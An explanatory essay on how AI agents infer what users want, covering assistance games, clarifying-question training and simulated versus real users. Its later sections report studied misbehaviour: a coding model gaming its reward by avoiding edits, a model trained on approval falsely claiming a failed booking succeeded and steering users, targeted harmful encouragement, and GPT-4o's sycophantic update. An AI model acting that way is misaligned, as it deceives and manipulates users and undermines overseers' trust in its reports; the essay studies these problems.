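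Developers infer what people want from their reactions, their conversations and the reasons they give. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and tracks how often they keep its edits. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues had a language model read real conversations and summarise what each user wanted. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses conversations in which people gave their own reasons for their messages, because ordinary logs leave those reasons out.

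Models that predict whether pedestrians will cross learned to rely on the human driver's braking, and an agent that imitates a skilled helper can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an office assistant cleaned up hundreds of folders and always knew from meetings what people wanted. She sorted 60% of the folders, archived 30% and removed duplicates from 10%. An agent that sees only the requests and copies her choices in the same proportions will be right 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). It also won't ask questions, because she never needed to. More logs of her work wouldn't help, because they don't include what she learned in the meetings.

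An agent's behavior also affects the data it is later trained on, just as a car that keeps driving makes pedestrians wait. If an agent never asks questions, its users may learn to spell everything out or stop giving it vague tasks. Questions will then look unnecessary in the next batch of training data.

### Assistance games

Developers usually reward an agent for producing what people approve of. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed rewarding it for achieving what the person wants, without telling it what that is. Researchers now call this an assistance game:

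- A human and a machine act in a shared world. At each step, both see its state, s, choose their actions, a_H and a_M, and see what the other chose.
- A parameter, θ, describes what the human wants. She knows it, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ.
- Both receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_M; θ), and try to maximise its total over time, with later rewards counting for less.

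The machine gets more reward if it learns what the human wants, so it needs no separate reward for watching her and asking questions. The human also has a reason to teach it. In an example from the paper, she makes two office supplies, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If only her own work counted, she would make two staples, but the machine would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth 0.02 less, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. A machine that expects people just to do the task as well as they can will misread someone who is trying to teach it.

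Games in which several players have private information are usually very hard to solve. Here only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces the game to a problem for a single decision-maker. An optimal strategy needs only the state of the world and the machine's current probabilities for θ.

### When asking beats acting

Suppose the user wants either her files sorted or the duplicates deleted, and the agent considers the two equally likely. It then sees her move a file into a new subfolder. It assumes that 60% of people who want sorting would do this, but only 20% of those who want duplicates deleted. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, gives

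P(sort | move) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75

Suppose the right job saves her 10 minutes. Sorting by mistake wastes five minutes of her time, deleting by mistake wastes an hour, and answering a question takes one minute. If p is the probability that she wants sorting, the expected saving in minutes is 15p − 5 for sorting, 10 − 70p for deleting and 9 for asking first.

| Files she has moved | Probability that she wants sorting | Sort now | Delete now | Ask first |
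|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 min | −25 min | 9 min |
| 1 | 75% | 6.3 min | −42.5 min | 9 min |
| 2 | 90% | 8.5 min | −53 min | 9 min |
| 3 | 96% | 9.5 min | −57.5 min | 9 min |

The agent should ask until the user has moved three files, then start sorting. To sort without asking, it must be more than 93% sure that she wants the files sorted. To delete without asking, it must be almost 99% sure that she wants them deleted, because a wrong deletion would do so much harm.

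### What if the agent is wrong about people?

The calculation depends on the agent's assumption about how people behave. Suppose 60% of those who want duplicates deleted also start by grouping their files. Moving a file then reveals nothing about what she wants, and the true probability stays at 50% however many files she moves. The agent still grows more confident with each file. After three, it is 96% sure and stops asking. It expects to save her 9.5 minutes but saves 2.5 on average.

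The main objection to assistance games is that very mild errors in a model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal, as Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded from a mathematical analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A machine that assumes she is choosing sensibly concludes that the nearby reward is worth about as much to her as the better one.

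Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) offer a partial reply in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too could construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. If real people meet those assumptions, research on better models of people will help agents infer goals more accurately.

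An agent can also allow for being wrong about what her actions mean. Suppose it gives a 20% chance that moving files means nothing. After she moves three files, it is only 81% sure that she wants sorting, so it still asks. However many files she moves, its confidence never exceeds 83%, which is below the 93% it needs to skip the question.

Another option is not to infer the goal at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the parts that a language model finds predictable, such as boilerplate, and leave the design decisions to the person. This avoids wrong guesses about her goal, but it wouldn't help much if she wanted a whole folder cleaned up while she was in a meeting.

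### Building a house without seeing the plan

Earlier researchers had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled one with more than 10^400. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft with help from an assistant that can't see the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each wrong one.

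A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong. AssistanceZero separates inference from action. Its network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search uses those predictions to choose an action. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two imitators, using a simulated builder:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions the builder needed |
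|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Imitates builders who could see the plan | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then imitates an expert helper who couldn't see it | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The first imitator learned from 10,000 simulated sessions but hardly helped, which fits the concern about copying people who know more. The expert helper's data came from only nine sessions, so the third row is weak evidence about imitation at larger scale.

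Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the second imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. After a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it could work out which others to remove.

The experiment also supports the objection about wrong models of people. The worst assistants had trained with simulated builders that pursued the goal almost perfectly. Those builders finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The best assistants had trained with builders that combined planning with imitation of real people. But everyone in the study had a complete plan to follow, so the study doesn't cover users who are still deciding what they want.

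*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the assistance game in which the human and the assistant play many rounds. With the paper's method, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would earn. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

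### Rewarding the whole conversation

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language-model agents, with the user's possible aims written as ordinary text. Most work on language models uses only parts of the assistance-game approach. The first is a reward based on more than the next reply. If developers reward each reply separately, an answer that looks finished tends to earn more than a question, even when the question would lead to a better result.

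Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by the conversations it is likely to lead to. A language model playing the user continues the conversation several times, typically for a couple of turns. The reply's reward is the average score of those conversations, where

score = task success − length penalty + a judge's rating of the interaction

Training a small Llama model this way improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the same model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest, with accuracy in mathematics rising from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of code that passed its tests rising from 11% to 13%.

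Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner than those who used the untrained one. They all began with only a rough idea of what to write, so unlike the Minecraft players, they were partly working out what they wanted.

The trained model also asked more needless clarifying questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If one question in ten were ambiguous, the training would add about four useful requests for clarification and 16 needless ones per 100 questions.

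### Learning which questions to ask

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, base their training on the value of a question:

value = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

In the folder example, once the user has moved one file, an answer would raise the expected saving from 6.25 to 10 minutes. That gain of 3.75 minutes is more than the one minute the question takes. After three files, the gain is only about half a minute, so asking is no longer worthwhile.

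To train an assistant on this idea, M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid up to 15 details from each. The assistant questioned a simulated user, who answered only what it asked, and then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. With one question per hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions the share stayed at about 14%, so training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses.

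The skill carried over to 76 real people, who tried to reproduce a photograph with an image generator. With the trained assistant, their results were closer to the photograph, and they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9. Its questions were longer and drew longer answers, so the exchanges averaged 267 words instead of 195, but a round took 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. People could always see the photograph, so this study also didn't test users who were undecided about what they wanted.

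The trained assistants were worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When M R and colleagues let them choose how many to ask simulated users, the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points, mostly because they asked too few.

*SpeakRL* (2025) also rewards clarifying questions, with a language model judging their quality, and reports a success rate 80% higher than the untrained model's. But asking more often isn't enough. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained agents with simulated customers, then hid about 40% of the sentences in the customers' replies. One agent's success rate on shop tasks fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. An agent that had trained with such gaps did no better, at 39.2%. On booking tasks, warning agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap, but barely changed their success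 rate.

One problem with the usual training method is that it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question got no more than a repeated failed search. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down what the task needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. They then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same point. On booking tasks with missing information, success rose from 72.0% to 76.8% for a smaller model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for a larger one. Repeated runs of one training setup differed by as much as 6.1 points, so the smaller model's gain could be chance. The agents also had some preparatory training that the comparison agents lacked, and no real people took part.

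### Does practice with simulated users carry over to people?

Simulated users tend to be more polite and forthcoming than real ones. To measure how much this matters, Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results.

When a language model simply played the user during training, the assistant learned to score better with that simulator, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the assistant 58.1% of the time. In automated tests, using a larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users' messages.

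Wu and colleagues and M R and colleagues also used role-playing simulators, but their assistants did help people. The reward may explain the difference. M R and colleagues based it on the number of details recovered, and Wu and colleagues based it partly on comparing the result with a known target. Suh and colleagues relied on language models' ratings of the conversation, and Zhou and colleagues found that language models often rate agents more favourably than people do.

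### Can an agent learn to steer its users?

Training on real users avoids the errors of simulation. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, this way and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test on users, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties without helping, much as a self-driving car could by stopping for everyone. It asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised bad code but didn't penalise writing no code. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

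A more serious risk is that an agent changes what users want, so that they become easier to satisfy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book travel, but the booking tool failed and users reacted badly when told about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

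In therapy conversations simulated by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to identify users who would reward harmful encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users. It behaved properly with nearly everyone else, so a test on average users could miss the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers designed some users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how common such manipulation is in real products.

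A milder version did reach the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and will give long-term satisfaction more weight.

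An assistance game doesn't reward approval as such, because the score depends on what the person wants. But the standard version assumes that her goal never changes. Real people do change their minds, so a developer has to decide which goal counts. Suppose bookings succeed 40% of the time, and an agent could talk 70% of users out of travelling before it tries to book:

| Goal used to score the agent | Success if it just tries to book | Success if it discourages people first |
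|---|---|---|
| What the user wants at the end | 40% | 82% |
| What the user wanted at the start | 40% | 12% |

Scoring an agent by the user's original goal removes its incentive to discourage people, but also penalises it for rightly warning someone about a hurricane. Developers could give some users the same facts in a neutral notice, then compare how many in each group change their plans. If many more do so after talking to the agent, it is probably steering them. They would have to repeat the comparison after each round of training, because an agent that learns from its users also learns from people it has already influenced.
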